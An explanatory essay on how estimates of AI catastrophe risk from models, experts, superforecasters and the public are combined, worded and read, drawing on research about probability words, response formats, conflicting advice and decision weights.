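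The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) works like a small panel of four models. Each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits probabilities with a short rationale, and the project publishes the unweighted median. The AIRO page says this happens every week so that the forecasts can respond to events. Because the forecasts can change weekly, each figure needs a date. The launch post gave a 6% chance of AI catastrophe by 2050, and Harford's column twelve days later gave less than 5%.

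The models forecast a higher long-run risk than people do. Their figure for 2050 is 6%, compared with 2% from the LEAP experts and under 1% from the superforecasters. Forecasts for 2050 also vary between models, from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

The institute's main argument for considering the models' forecasts is that one model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. That result is a good reason to take the models' short-run forecasts seriously, but it has the same limitation as a superforecaster's record when the question is catastrophe by 2050.

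Kauk's study used many more models and required much less work from each. On 6 November 2026, Kauk gave 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 researcher survey's question word for word, with no web access. Each model gave a probability, a range and a brief explanation, and Kauk ran every query five times. The models' estimates varied a fifth as much as the researchers' had. In 88% of answers, the model chose loss of control over AI as the main cause.

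A minister could easily take this for 241 opinions in near-perfect agreement. Averaging many forecasts improves accuracy because different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Mistakes that everyone shares don't cancel at all. If every forecaster is equally reliable and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r, then n forecasters are worth only this many independent ones:

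n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 241 models and an invented correlation of 0.5, the answer is about two. Even with a correlation of 0.1 it is under ten.

Nobody knows the true correlation, but there are good reasons to expect it to be high. Language models learn from overlapping text, including the published surveys, and developers use similar methods to shape their answers. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, researchers, experts or similar sources, and more models may have drawn on these without mentioning them. The models released after early March 2026 also agreed more closely than older ones, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points instead of 5.5.

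Copying may not be the whole explanation. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical estimate rising from 7% at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Kauk raises the possibility that stronger models have some information about their own capabilities, and proposes testing this by training models without the published estimates and seeing whether the answers persist. Until someone does that, an official who reads that researchers say 10% and then gets 10% from a chatbot should count the two as one piece of evidence, because the chatbot may well be repeating the same survey.

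Human estimates have a milder version of the problem. The tournament's organisers gave participants earlier expert estimates as background reading, and most people who forecast AI risk know the same few arguments. Agreement between a survey and a panel is therefore evidence, but weaker than agreement between two independent groups would be.

### How people take disagreement

Ambiguity is uncertainty about a probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins, even though they have no reason to think either colour is more common in the second. This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion.

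Two experts can leave a listener uncertain by both saying "somewhere between 1% and 10%", or by one saying 1% and the other 10%. Someone who trusts both equally learns roughly the same thing either way. *Conflict Aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people preferred vague sources who agreed over precise sources who contradicted each other. Smithson called this preference conflict aversion. People also thought the conflicting sources were less credible.

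In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked insurers in the United States to set premiums for floods, hurricanes and house fires. Sometimes the insurers had an exact probability. Sometimes groups of experts agreed on a range, and sometimes each group gave an exact figure but the figures differed. The insurers charged more under both kinds of ambiguity than they did for an exact probability. When experts conflicted, they charged more for floods and hurricanes than when experts agreed on a range, but less for house fires.

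The result for fires is a reason not to treat conflict aversion as a law. AI catastrophe would hit everyone at once, which makes it more like a flood or hurricane than a fire, so an insurer would probably charge more if estimates of it conflicted. Raising the premium is a simple way for an insurer to be careful, just as Ellsberg's gambler can choose the other urn. A legislator deciding whether to slow AI development has no such option, because the losses from slowing down are uncertain too, so ambiguity aversion alone doesn't determine which way the legislator should lean.

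Unlike the insurers, some people who read conflicting AI estimates discount the whole subject. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless" and therefore reveal little about the world. Hanania similarly complains, from a layperson's position, that one can usually trust an expert consensus, but the AI researchers' figures suggest a field that can't agree on anything.

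This objection has merit. Grace and colleagues themselves observe that when answers differ this much, few of them can be close to the truth. But some of the spread that bothers Véliz comes from differences between the questions. Véliz cites both a 30.5% chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200 and the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. These forecasts cover different outcomes and dates, so they would differ somewhat even if the same person had made both. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably more accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody has a clue.

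Experts' ignorance about a risk is not evidence that the risk is low. If experts had no idea whether a bridge would hold, few people would drive across it. Wide disagreement is a reason to move away from any one expert's figure, and someone who had been relying on the superforecasters' 0.38% should raise their estimate.

### Adding forecasts together

Decision-makers often hear forecasts one at a time and combine them themselves, and how they do so depends on whether the forecasts are in numbers or words. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, ran eight studies with 7,334 participants. When two advisers each gave an event a 60% chance, people tended to average the forecasts and stay near 60%. When both advisers called it "likely", people were more inclined to treat the second opinion as extra support and conclude that the event was "very likely". Similarly, two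 forecasts of "unlikely" made an event seem less likely than either adviser had suggested. The effect also appeared in decisions about what to buy.

Neither habit is always right, because the correct answer depends on how much the advisers' evidence overlaps. Suppose the minister starts at 50%, and each of two advisers has evidence that would move a neutral person to 60%, which is odds of 1.5. If their evidence is entirely separate, the minister should multiply 1.5 by 1.5 to get odds of 2.25, or a probability of 69%. If both advisers are relying on the same report, the second adds nothing and the answer is 60%.

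Estimates of AI catastrophe rely on much of the same evidence, so it is usually better to average them. An official who hears that AI researchers think a catastrophe unlikely, and then that an expert panel agrees, may decide it's very unlikely. If both groups instead gave 5%, the official would be more likely to stay near 5%. This is an extrapolation, since Mislavsky and Gaertig weren't studying officials or human extinction, but an adviser can easily give the numbers and say whether the two groups used the same evidence.

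### The bin Laden raid

Barack Obama's decision about Osama bin Laden's suspected compound in Pakistan is the best-documented case of a leader receiving several conflicting probabilities for one event. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015) describes the debate in spring 2011, when estimates of the probability that bin Laden was living there ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%. The leader of the CIA team that had worked on the case said 95%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%.

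Obama asked why the figures were so far apart. According to Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012), Morell replied that the analysts had the same information but different professional experience. Those who had spent recent years disrupting terrorist plots were confident, while those who had lived through the intelligence failure over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction were not. Morell thought the evidence for those weapons had been stronger than the evidence for bin Laden. Obama eventually told the room that it was a flip of a coin, and later complained of getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

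Friedman and Zeckhauser think this was the wrong lesson. Conflicting probabilities can always be combined into one figure by weighting each estimate according to how much one trusts it. The simple average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. By treating such a spread as fifty-fifty, the president reasoned like the teenager who said "it could; it could not", and ignored the fact that most of the estimates were above 50%.

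In fairness to Obama, the four estimates weren't independent readings of the evidence. If Morell was right, the difference between 60% and 95% mostly reflected temperament and professional history. Averaging the estimates is still reasonable, but the result deserves less confidence than an average of four independent ones. The coin-flip remark was also useful because it stopped anyone in the room from treating 95% as settled. Obama judged that even odds were good enough and ordered the raid.

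### What a decision-maker loses with one figure

Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument is strong when someone has to choose immediately and can't revisit the choice. The decision-maker has to act on some probability, and a well-weighted single figure is all the choice requires. The argument is weaker when the decision-maker can wait.

Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend that analysts use "confidence" to mean how far an estimate might shift as new information comes in, because this affects whether to wait before acting. A gambler facing a 50% chance gains nothing by delaying a bet until midnight if the outcome depends on a coin toss tomorrow, but should wait, and might pay well to do so, if it depends on the contents of an envelope that someone will open this evening. AI risk estimates are somewhat like the envelope. The median LEAP expert puts the risk by 2100 at 2% in one scenario and 10% in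 another, and people will know by about 2030 which scenario they're in. A legislator who sees only the overall 5% doesn't learn that information that could greatly change the estimate is coming, or that a law with stricter rules triggered by rapid progress might work in both scenarios.

A single figure can also describe a view that nobody holds. If half a panel says 0.1% and the other half says 20%, the mean is about 10%. The two halves would probably recommend different policies, and neither would recommend the policy suited to 10%. The minister would gain more from knowing why they disagree than from a more precise average. In the LEAP rationales, forecasters disagreed about whether a disaster could ever reach a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first.

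A low estimate is easy to misuse when it assumes that governments will step in. If a forecaster says 1% for that reason, and a minister reads the 1% and decides there is no need to step in, the forecast no longer applies. A reader responding to Hanania's essay objected that some optimists surely assume regulation is coming, so their optimism isn't a valid argument against regulating. The median combines their estimates with those of people who think the technology is harmless, and a legislator can't separate the two afterwards.

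Organisers can avoid the problem by asking for two estimates instead of one. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated each risk both under business as usual and on the assumption that people adopt pragmatic mitigations. Under business as usual, they put 18 of 24 risks above a 10% chance of catastrophe, by that study's much lower threshold. With mitigations, the number fell to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The individual probabilities are as open to doubt as any others, but comparing them shows a legislator how much difference the experts think mitigation would make.

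## Words, percentages and "one in X"

An adviser telling a minister about a 5% risk can write "very unlikely", "5%", "5 in 100" or "1 in 20". The three numerical forms are equivalent, and "very unlikely" covers 5% on a scale that climate scientists have used, but readers react to the four differently. The form also matters when a survey asks people for their own estimates, because people give different numbers in different answer formats.

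### Why organisations tie words to numbers

In 1951 US intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was "a serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, described in a 1964 essay how an official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

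Kent proposed a scale that tied each phrase to a range of odds. Many intelligence agencies now use such scales, and so does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. An author works out a probability, then writes the phrase assigned to the range that contains it.

Organisations have reasons to express a probability in words, even though printing the number would be simpler. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) points out that experts who can't agree on a number may still agree on a phrase with a wide range, and might otherwise leave the outcome out of the report. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) adds that writers find words easier to produce and doubt that readers can handle numbers. Organisations may also prefer words because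 vague forecasts are harder to prove wrong. However, people who receive forecasts tend to prefer numbers.

This is how some of the estimates of AI catastrophe would look on the IPCC's 2001 scale and on the one NATO adopted for intelligence work in 2016:

| Estimate | IPCC phrase | NATO phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median, extinction by 2100) | Extremely unlikely | Highly unlikely |
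| 5% (AI researchers' median in 2023, extinction or severe disempowerment) | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| 10% (AI researchers' median in the next round) | On the line between "very unlikely" and "unlikely" | Unlikely |
| 16.2% (AI researchers' mean in 2023) | Unlikely | Unlikely |

NATO's lowest phrase covers everything below 10%, so a minister who reads "highly unlikely" can't tell the superforecasters' estimate from one 13 times as high. Many estimates of AI catastrophe fall in that range, though an analyst judging whether an army will cross a border may rarely need such distinctions. The choice between the median and the mean of a single survey also changes the phrase on both scales, and a reader who sees only the phrase can't notice this.

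### How readers take the words

A scale works only if readers use it. Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson (2014) tested whether they do in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing the phrases "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely", and gave their best, lowest and highest estimates of the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, counts almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

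One group could consult the IPCC's table of phrases and ranges, while the other saw the range beside the phrase each time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% read the phrases as the IPCC meant them, and this rose to 40% when the numbers were given. Printing the range also brought the interpretations of readers of different languages closer together. It adds only a few characters, but most people still misread the phrases.

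The drift towards 50% makes likely events seem less certain and unlikely events more probable. Someone who reads that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent will underestimate how sure the scientists are, and someone who reads that AI is "very unlikely" to cause human extinction will probably imagine a higher figure than the author had in mind.

Readers' language and country also affect how they interpret probability words. *Lost in translation*, a comparison of the Chinese and British public, found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's intended meanings and varied more from person to person. An international body that described AI risk only in words could therefore give its member governments different impressions, even with approved translations.

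N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft an IPCC summary for policymakers, didn't think this was a problem. Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting on the study in 2014, quote him as saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and that none "raised any serious objection". But people who misunderstand a phrase usually don't know it, so they don't object. For example, the official who misread Kent's "serious possibility" found out only by asking.

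Budescu also suggests changing the scale to fit its readers. He and his colleagues asked people what the four phrases meant in daily life, and used the American answers to set new boundaries. Australian and British readers' interpretations of the IPCC sentences fell within the new ranges about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the official ones. The official scale's main fault was that its ranges for "very unlikely" and "very likely" were much narrower and more extreme than in ordinary usage. For AI, however, widening "very unlikely" would put even more estimates under one phrase. Budescu's other proposal, which suits AI better, is that an author always print a range beside the phrase. The author could narrow the range where the evidence allowed, as in "likely (65%–75%)".

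### Words, numbers or both

Mandel and Irwin tested whether the words are still needed when the numbers are printed, using 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Each participant saw the NATO scale, then read about a humanitarian crisis that threatened 1,000 displaced civilians. An analyst forecast either that half of them would survive or that half would die. Some participants read that this outcome was "likely" or "unlikely", some read only the range (60%–90% or 10%–40%), and some read both. They then gave their best estimate of the probability the analyst had in mind.

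Among participants who had seen the full scale, the results were:

| What the forecast contained | Best estimates inside NATO's range | Answers within a point of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 40% | 37% |
| Words and numbers | 69% | 9% |
| Numbers only | 69% | 6% |

Adding words to the numbers did not help. On their own, the words did badly, with the typical answer at or near 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Much of this came from people who answered "fifty-fifty", and when Mandel and Irwin removed them, the medians for both words moved into the right ranges. About one in ten of those who saw only words answered 50% and also gave 50% as both the lowest and highest possible values. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people, who were no worse at arithmetic than the rest, can't easily turn a probability word into a number.

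Participants could press a button to see the scale again before answering, and about half did. This helped those who had only words, but they still did worse than people who had numbers. This is discouraging for organisations that print a scale only at the front of a report, since few busy officials will turn back to it.

Among people shown a numerical range such as "10%–40%", 31% gave a best estimate outside it, even though the forecast stayed on the screen while they answered. Some may have disagreed with the analyst and given their own estimate, although the question asked for the analyst's.

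In other cases, adding words can mislead people about a risk. Mandel and Irwin describe a 2016 study in which Knapp and colleagues told people about the side effects of a cancer treatment. People overestimated the risk when they read "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated it far more when they also read "common". "Common" is an official label for this frequency, but few patients would call it common. Printing "unlikely" beside a 10% estimate of the chance of human extinction could mislead in the other direction, by making the risk sound like nothing to worry about.

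### The advice inside a word

"Unlikely" can sound like a recommendation not to act. If a friend says it's "doubtful" that they will come to dinner, the host doesn't cook for them. If the friend says there's "some chance", the host might, though both phrases suggest a low probability.

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested how using words or numbers affects a forecaster's reputation. In two experiments with 859 people in total, participants imagined asking a financial adviser about a stock. Some were told that a large rise was "unlikely", or that it had "about a 20% chance" (25% in the second experiment). Others got a high forecast, in words or numbers. Participants then learned what the stock had done and rated the adviser's accuracy, trustworthiness and share of the credit or blame.

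Collins and Mandel found that when an adviser gave a low probability that a stock would rise and it rose anyway, the adviser kept more credibility if they had used a number instead of a word such as "unlikely". Jenkins, Harris and Lark had already found this for both single figures and ranges in *When unlikely outcomes occur*. But when the stock did not rise, Collins and Mandel found that the adviser who had said "unlikely" had more credibility. For high probabilities, the choice between words and numbers made no difference.

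Collins and Mandel's explanation is that "unlikely" amounts to "don't buy", whereas "a 20% chance" is unclear as advice because it mentions a rise that might happen. Participants in the second experiment judged words clearer as advice and numbers clearer as probabilities. They found the adviser more credible when the implied advice was good than when it was bad. Once Collins and Mandel took this into account, credibility did not depend on how close the stated probability had been to the outcome. The same participants translated "unlikely" as 48% on average, so many of them had understood the advice but not the probability.

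If people judge AI experts in the same way, the experts have an incentive to give low forecasts in words rather than numbers. The public can judge a forecast of extinction only while extinction hasn't happened, and when the event hadn't happened, a low forecast in words earned more credit than a number. An expert who says "10%" would therefore risk their reputation more than one who says "unlikely", even if both hold the same belief. This extrapolates from judgments of imaginary stock tips, and it applies less to catastrophes that leave survivors.

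Collins and Mandel advise experts to separate forecasts from advice by giving the forecast as a number and arguing openly for the advice. An adviser could tell a minister that the estimate is 5%, then explain why a 5% chance of human extinction does or doesn't justify a licensing law. If the adviser says "very unlikely" instead, the phrase conveys advice as well as a forecast, and the minister may not notice the advice.

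### When the outcome is severe

The number people attach to a probability word also depends on the event it describes. They take a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid, because they know it rains more in London. Severity also has an effect, but it is harder to isolate because the worst events tend to be rare.

Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people what probability a doctor meant by phrases such as "slight chance" when talking about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. As Patt and Schrag describe it, participants at first gave lower probabilities for more serious conditions, which they assumed were less common. After being told that the conditions were equally common, they gave higher probabilities for more serious conditions, except that the probabilities fell again for life-threatening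 ones.

Harris and Corner (2011) also found that people interpreted the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome was more severe. A plausible reason is that underestimating a grave danger usually does more harm than overestimating it, so people tend to choose the higher interpretation.

Patt and Schrag's own experiment seems to contradict this. They gave 152 science students at Boston University one of two forecasts for September, a devastating hurricane or early snow flurries. Students who had to describe a 10% chance in words chose stronger words for the hurricane. Students who had to interpret the phrase "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" most often chose 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow. Those describing the hurricane exaggerated the danger and those interpreting the description discounted it, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Harris and Corner attribute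 the lower numbers for the hurricane to base rates, since students in Boston may think such hurricanes are rarer than early snow.

Patt and Schrag identify a risk in using a fixed scale of probability words. A writer who follows the scale can't exaggerate, but readers may still discount the words as exaggerated and so underestimate how likely the worst outcomes are. Readers have additional reasons to expect exaggeration about AI, because some of them suspect that companies and campaigners gain from alarming forecasts.

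Extinction is the most severe possible outcome, so people should read a higher number into "unlikely", but it has also never happened, which should lower that number. Weber and Hilton found that the number dropped for life-threatening conditions, which is another reason not to assume that severity has the stronger effect.

Numbers reduce this problem but don't remove it. *The Effect of Catastrophe Potential on the Interpretation of Numerical Probabilities* (1997) found that people rated the same numerical probability as larger when it belonged to a hazard that could cause a catastrophe. In Windschitl and Weber's *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, participants read that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. They tended to call this "somewhat unlikely" if they believed the trip was to Calcutta and "quite unlikely" if they believed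 it was to Honolulu. The Calcutta group also later remembered a higher figure.

Readers can therefore know the number but describe the risk to themselves in words that don't match it. An official may correctly repeat "5%" in a meeting and still feel that extinction is far less likely than that, because it seems like something out of a film.

### Asking the public about extinction in two ways

All of these studies examine how people use someone else's estimate, but the largest known effect of format on estimates of AI catastrophe appeared when people gave their own.

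Alongside the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave their probabilities as percentages. Their medians were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the tournament experts' 6% and 3%.

In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked members of the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Participants first saw ten examples of probabilities in this form, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

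| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

No difference between groups of forecasters comes close to this. The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters were apart by a factor of eight.

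#### What caused the drop

The organisers changed at least two things together, the form of the answer and the examples. Either could have caused the drop, or both.

Asking for a percentage or for "1 in X" could affect the answer because people are used to percentages in elections and weather forecasts, where most figures are well away from zero. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero. Asked for "1 in X", which people know from lotteries, the same person may answer one in a million. One reader commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested that part of the public holds just this vague belief and expresses it in very different numbers depending on the question.

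The examples could have affected participants' answers through anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number the person has just seen. Participants who had been thinking about lightning deaths and future presidents had very small probabilities in mind. They may also have taken the examples as a hint about how large an answer the researchers expected.

Separating the causes would take an experiment with four groups:

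| | Examples of rare events | Examples of common events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | Lightning shown as about 0.0003% | A die landing on five shown as about 17% |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Lightning shown as 1 in 300,000 | The same die shown as 1 in 6 |

The examples would be responsible if everyone who saw rare events gave tiny answers, and the format would be responsible if everyone who answered as "1 in X" gave them. Another commenter proposed a test like this, with a 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident among the common examples. The follow-up survey matches only the bottom-left box. Its participants also came from a sample that had already been asked the question in percentages, so an ideal test would use new people in every group.

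#### Which answer to believe

The tiny figures have problems of their own, so we can't simply treat them as what the public really thinks and dismiss the percentages as an illusion. They imply that human extinction by 2100 from any cause is less likely than a randomly chosen newborn becoming US president. Mammal species last very roughly a million years on average. At that rate, the chance of extinction from natural causes alone over the same period would be about 1 in 13,000. Humans are more widespread and resourceful than most mammals, but an estimate of 1 in 15 million puts the risk over a thousand times lower than that, even with nuclear weapons and AI included.

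The Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes a more general difficulty. People usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but greatly overestimate them when asked to think about them. Survey questions may therefore create part of the worry they are meant to measure.

Most members of the public probably have no estimate of the chance of AI extinction in mind, and form one when an interviewer asks. Survey results are unstable even when the question asks for a percentage. Rethink Priorities (2024) cites an earlier US poll in which the most common answer for AI extinction by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was about 15%, over seven times the graduates' 2%. The poll and the tournament survey questioned different groups, so wording alone may not explain the gap. But a legislator who reads that "the public thinks there is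 a 15% chance" should know that another legitimate survey could have produced 2%, or something close to zero.

#### Whether experts would do the same

The organisers didn't give the "1 in X" version to the AI experts or the superforecasters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants. Experts had mostly thought about the question before, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters were also willing to go below 1% when answering as a percentage (their median was 0.38%), which is consistent with a weaker effect.

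The commenter who raised the issue replied that "weaker" could still mean large. If the new form lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only a thousand, their 3% would become 0.003%, and few governments would hold hearings on a risk that small. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledges in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of such improbable events.

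An experiment on a different risk found that response scales can influence professionals' estimates too. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to judge how likely patients were to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. Clinicians given a scale with more steps among the small probabilities gave lower estimates, and instruction in how to make such judgements did not remove the effect. The shift was much smaller than the one in the tournament's survey, but these specialists were judging the sort of case they see at work, whereas AI researchers have no such practice with extinction.

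The organisers of the next researcher survey could easily test whether the answer format affects estimates by randomly giving half the respondents a "1 in X" question, much as they already vary the wording. Until someone does this, the experts' medians deserve more trust than the public's, but we won't know how much they depend on asking for a percentage.

### Reading the same risk in different forms

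Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor also studied how clinicians read estimates. They described a hospital patient, Mr Jones, and gave clinicians another expert's assessment of how dangerous he was. Some read that patients like Mr Jones had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, and 21% of them refused to discharge him. Others read that 20 of every 100 patients like him would commit such an act, and 41% refused.

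The difference seems to come from what the clinicians pictured. Those given a 20% chance pictured one man who would probably harm nobody, while those given "20 of every 100" pictured twenty violent men and could easily imagine Mr Jones among them. Both groups had the same information about him, and all the clinicians made such decisions professionally. Psychologists call the "out of 100" version a frequency format.

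A frequency format can make a probability easier to understand, as the psychiatrist who prescribed Prozac found, but it can also make a risk more frightening. An adviser who switches to it for clarity should expect both effects. With AI catastrophe the hundred cases would have to be imaginary, but "in 5 of 100 worlds like ours, AI kills everyone" may still produce the same kind of vivid image. However, "a 5% chance that AI kills everyone" is already frightening, so changing the format may make less difference than it did for Mr Jones.

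The size of the numbers in a frequency also affects how people judge it. In experiments by Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), people could win money by drawing a red jelly bean from a bowl. Many preferred a bowl with 9 red beans among 100 to one with 1 red bean among 10, although the second offered better odds. Some said they knew this but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. Psychologists call this the ratio bias. Similarly, people in Yamagishi (1997) rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 of every 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 of every 100, although the second rate is nearly twice the first.

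Pighin and colleagues (2011) found that people judged a medical risk written in the "1 in X" form, such as "1 in 200", to be larger and more worrying than the same risk written as "5 in 1,000". The ratio bias would predict the opposite, because 5 is the larger numerator. Perhaps readers of "1 in 200" imagine being the one. Sirota and colleagues (2014) re-examined the effect and concluded that it was real but smaller than first thought. An adviser choosing between "1 in 20" and "50 in 1,000" would therefore learn more about how officials will react by testing both on a few colleagues than by relying on either bias.

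"One in X" also makes risks awkward to compare, because a larger X means a smaller risk. The researchers' 5% is 1 in 20 and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 263. A hurried reader can easily mistake the second for the larger risk, and will struggle to see that the first is about 13 times as large.

### Giving an estimate and reading one

Using frequencies instead of percentages can lower the estimates people give, even though it makes a given estimate seem more worrying. When Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked clinicians for their own estimates, those who answered in frequencies gave lower figures on average than those who answered in percentages. But at any given figure, clinicians who had answered in frequencies regarded the patient as more dangerous.

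Writing a risk as "1 in 200" makes it seem somewhat larger to readers, but members of the public gave much lower estimates of extinction risk when asked to fill in the X in "1 in X" after seeing a list of rare events.

An official who receives a figure can control only how others read it. Converting a survey's 5% to "1 in 20" preserves the number and may alarm a committee more or less than the percentage would, but it doesn't show what the researchers would have answered if asked for "1 in X". The briefing should therefore state the form of the original question, especially when it compares two surveys. If one panel answered in percentages and another in "1 in X", converting both to percentages makes them look comparable and hides a difference in method that came with a 600,000-fold difference in the answer among college graduates.

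## Small chances of very large losses

A decision-maker who understands an estimate still has to weigh the chance of a disaster against how bad it would be. The standard method is to multiply the two. A 1% chance of losing $4,000 and a 10% chance of losing $400 both have an expected loss of $40, so someone who cares only about the average result should pay up to $40 to avoid either. At low probabilities, people often instead treat the chance as zero or react to the disaster almost regardless of how likely it is.

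### Treating a small chance as zero

In *Insurance for low-probability hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss of 4 cents. In a second experiment, with a 1% chance of losing $40, the bids split in the same way and stayed split over 50 rounds.

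*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* found a similar division when the stakes were larger and the probabilities much smaller. Many people would pay nothing for protection, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was ambiguous, fewer people offered nothing, and those who offered something offered more. Estimates of AI catastrophe are very ambiguous, which may make them harder to ignore than exact estimates of the same size.

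The evidence on whether people ignore small risks is mixed. In *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses*, Laury, McInnes and Swarthout kept the expected loss and the insurer's mark-up constant and found that participants bought more insurance against the less likely losses. An adviser therefore can't assume that a committee will ignore a 1% risk, because some members may ignore it while others think of little else.

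Ignoring a small risk can be sensible for one person on one occasion. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, cites a study in which people were told that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. But someone who makes 40,000 trips in a lifetime faces a total risk of about 1%. Governments have to consider how small risks add up across large populations. A 1 in 500,000 risk of death is hardly worth one person's attention, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them will die.

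### Probability weighting

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known account of how people use probabilities when they choose. According to the theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a *decision weight*, which differs from the probability. Researchers infer these weights from people's choices, so the weights don't measure what people believe the probability is. For example, a minister can sincerely say that the chance of an outcome is 5% and act as though it were 11%.

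In their 1992 version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman used this formula:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. For losses, they estimated γ at 0.69, which gives these weights:

| Probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 99% | 95% |

People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. They also give too little weight to changes in the middle of the scale. The AI researchers' median estimate doubled from 5% to 10%, but the corresponding weight in the table rises by only about half.

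By this formula, people value cutting a risk from 1% to zero about two and a half times as much as cutting it from 4% to 3%, though both remove one percentage point. Psychologists call this the certainty effect. This is a problem for AI policy, because no law can promise to eliminate the risk, and people tend to undervalue measures that only reduce it.

The formula describes a typical person's choices, so it can't reproduce the split in the insurance bids. A group may overweight a 1% risk on average even though many of its members give it no weight.

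### Reacting to the outcome whatever its chance

An experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) suggests that the weight people give a 1% chance depends on whether the loss is money or pain. In prospect theory, the weight is the same for both. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a study that carried some chance of a $20 penalty or of a short, painful electric shock. The median offer to avoid the penalty was $1 when its chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the median offers were $7 and $10.

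The decision weights in the table predict offers about 24 times as high at a 99% chance as at a 1% chance. The offers for the penalty came fairly near that, but the offers for the shock were only 1.4 times as high. People seem to have pictured the shock and offered money to stop picturing it. Sunstein calls this *probability neglect* and argues that strong emotion leads people to focus on the bad outcome and think too little about how likely it is.

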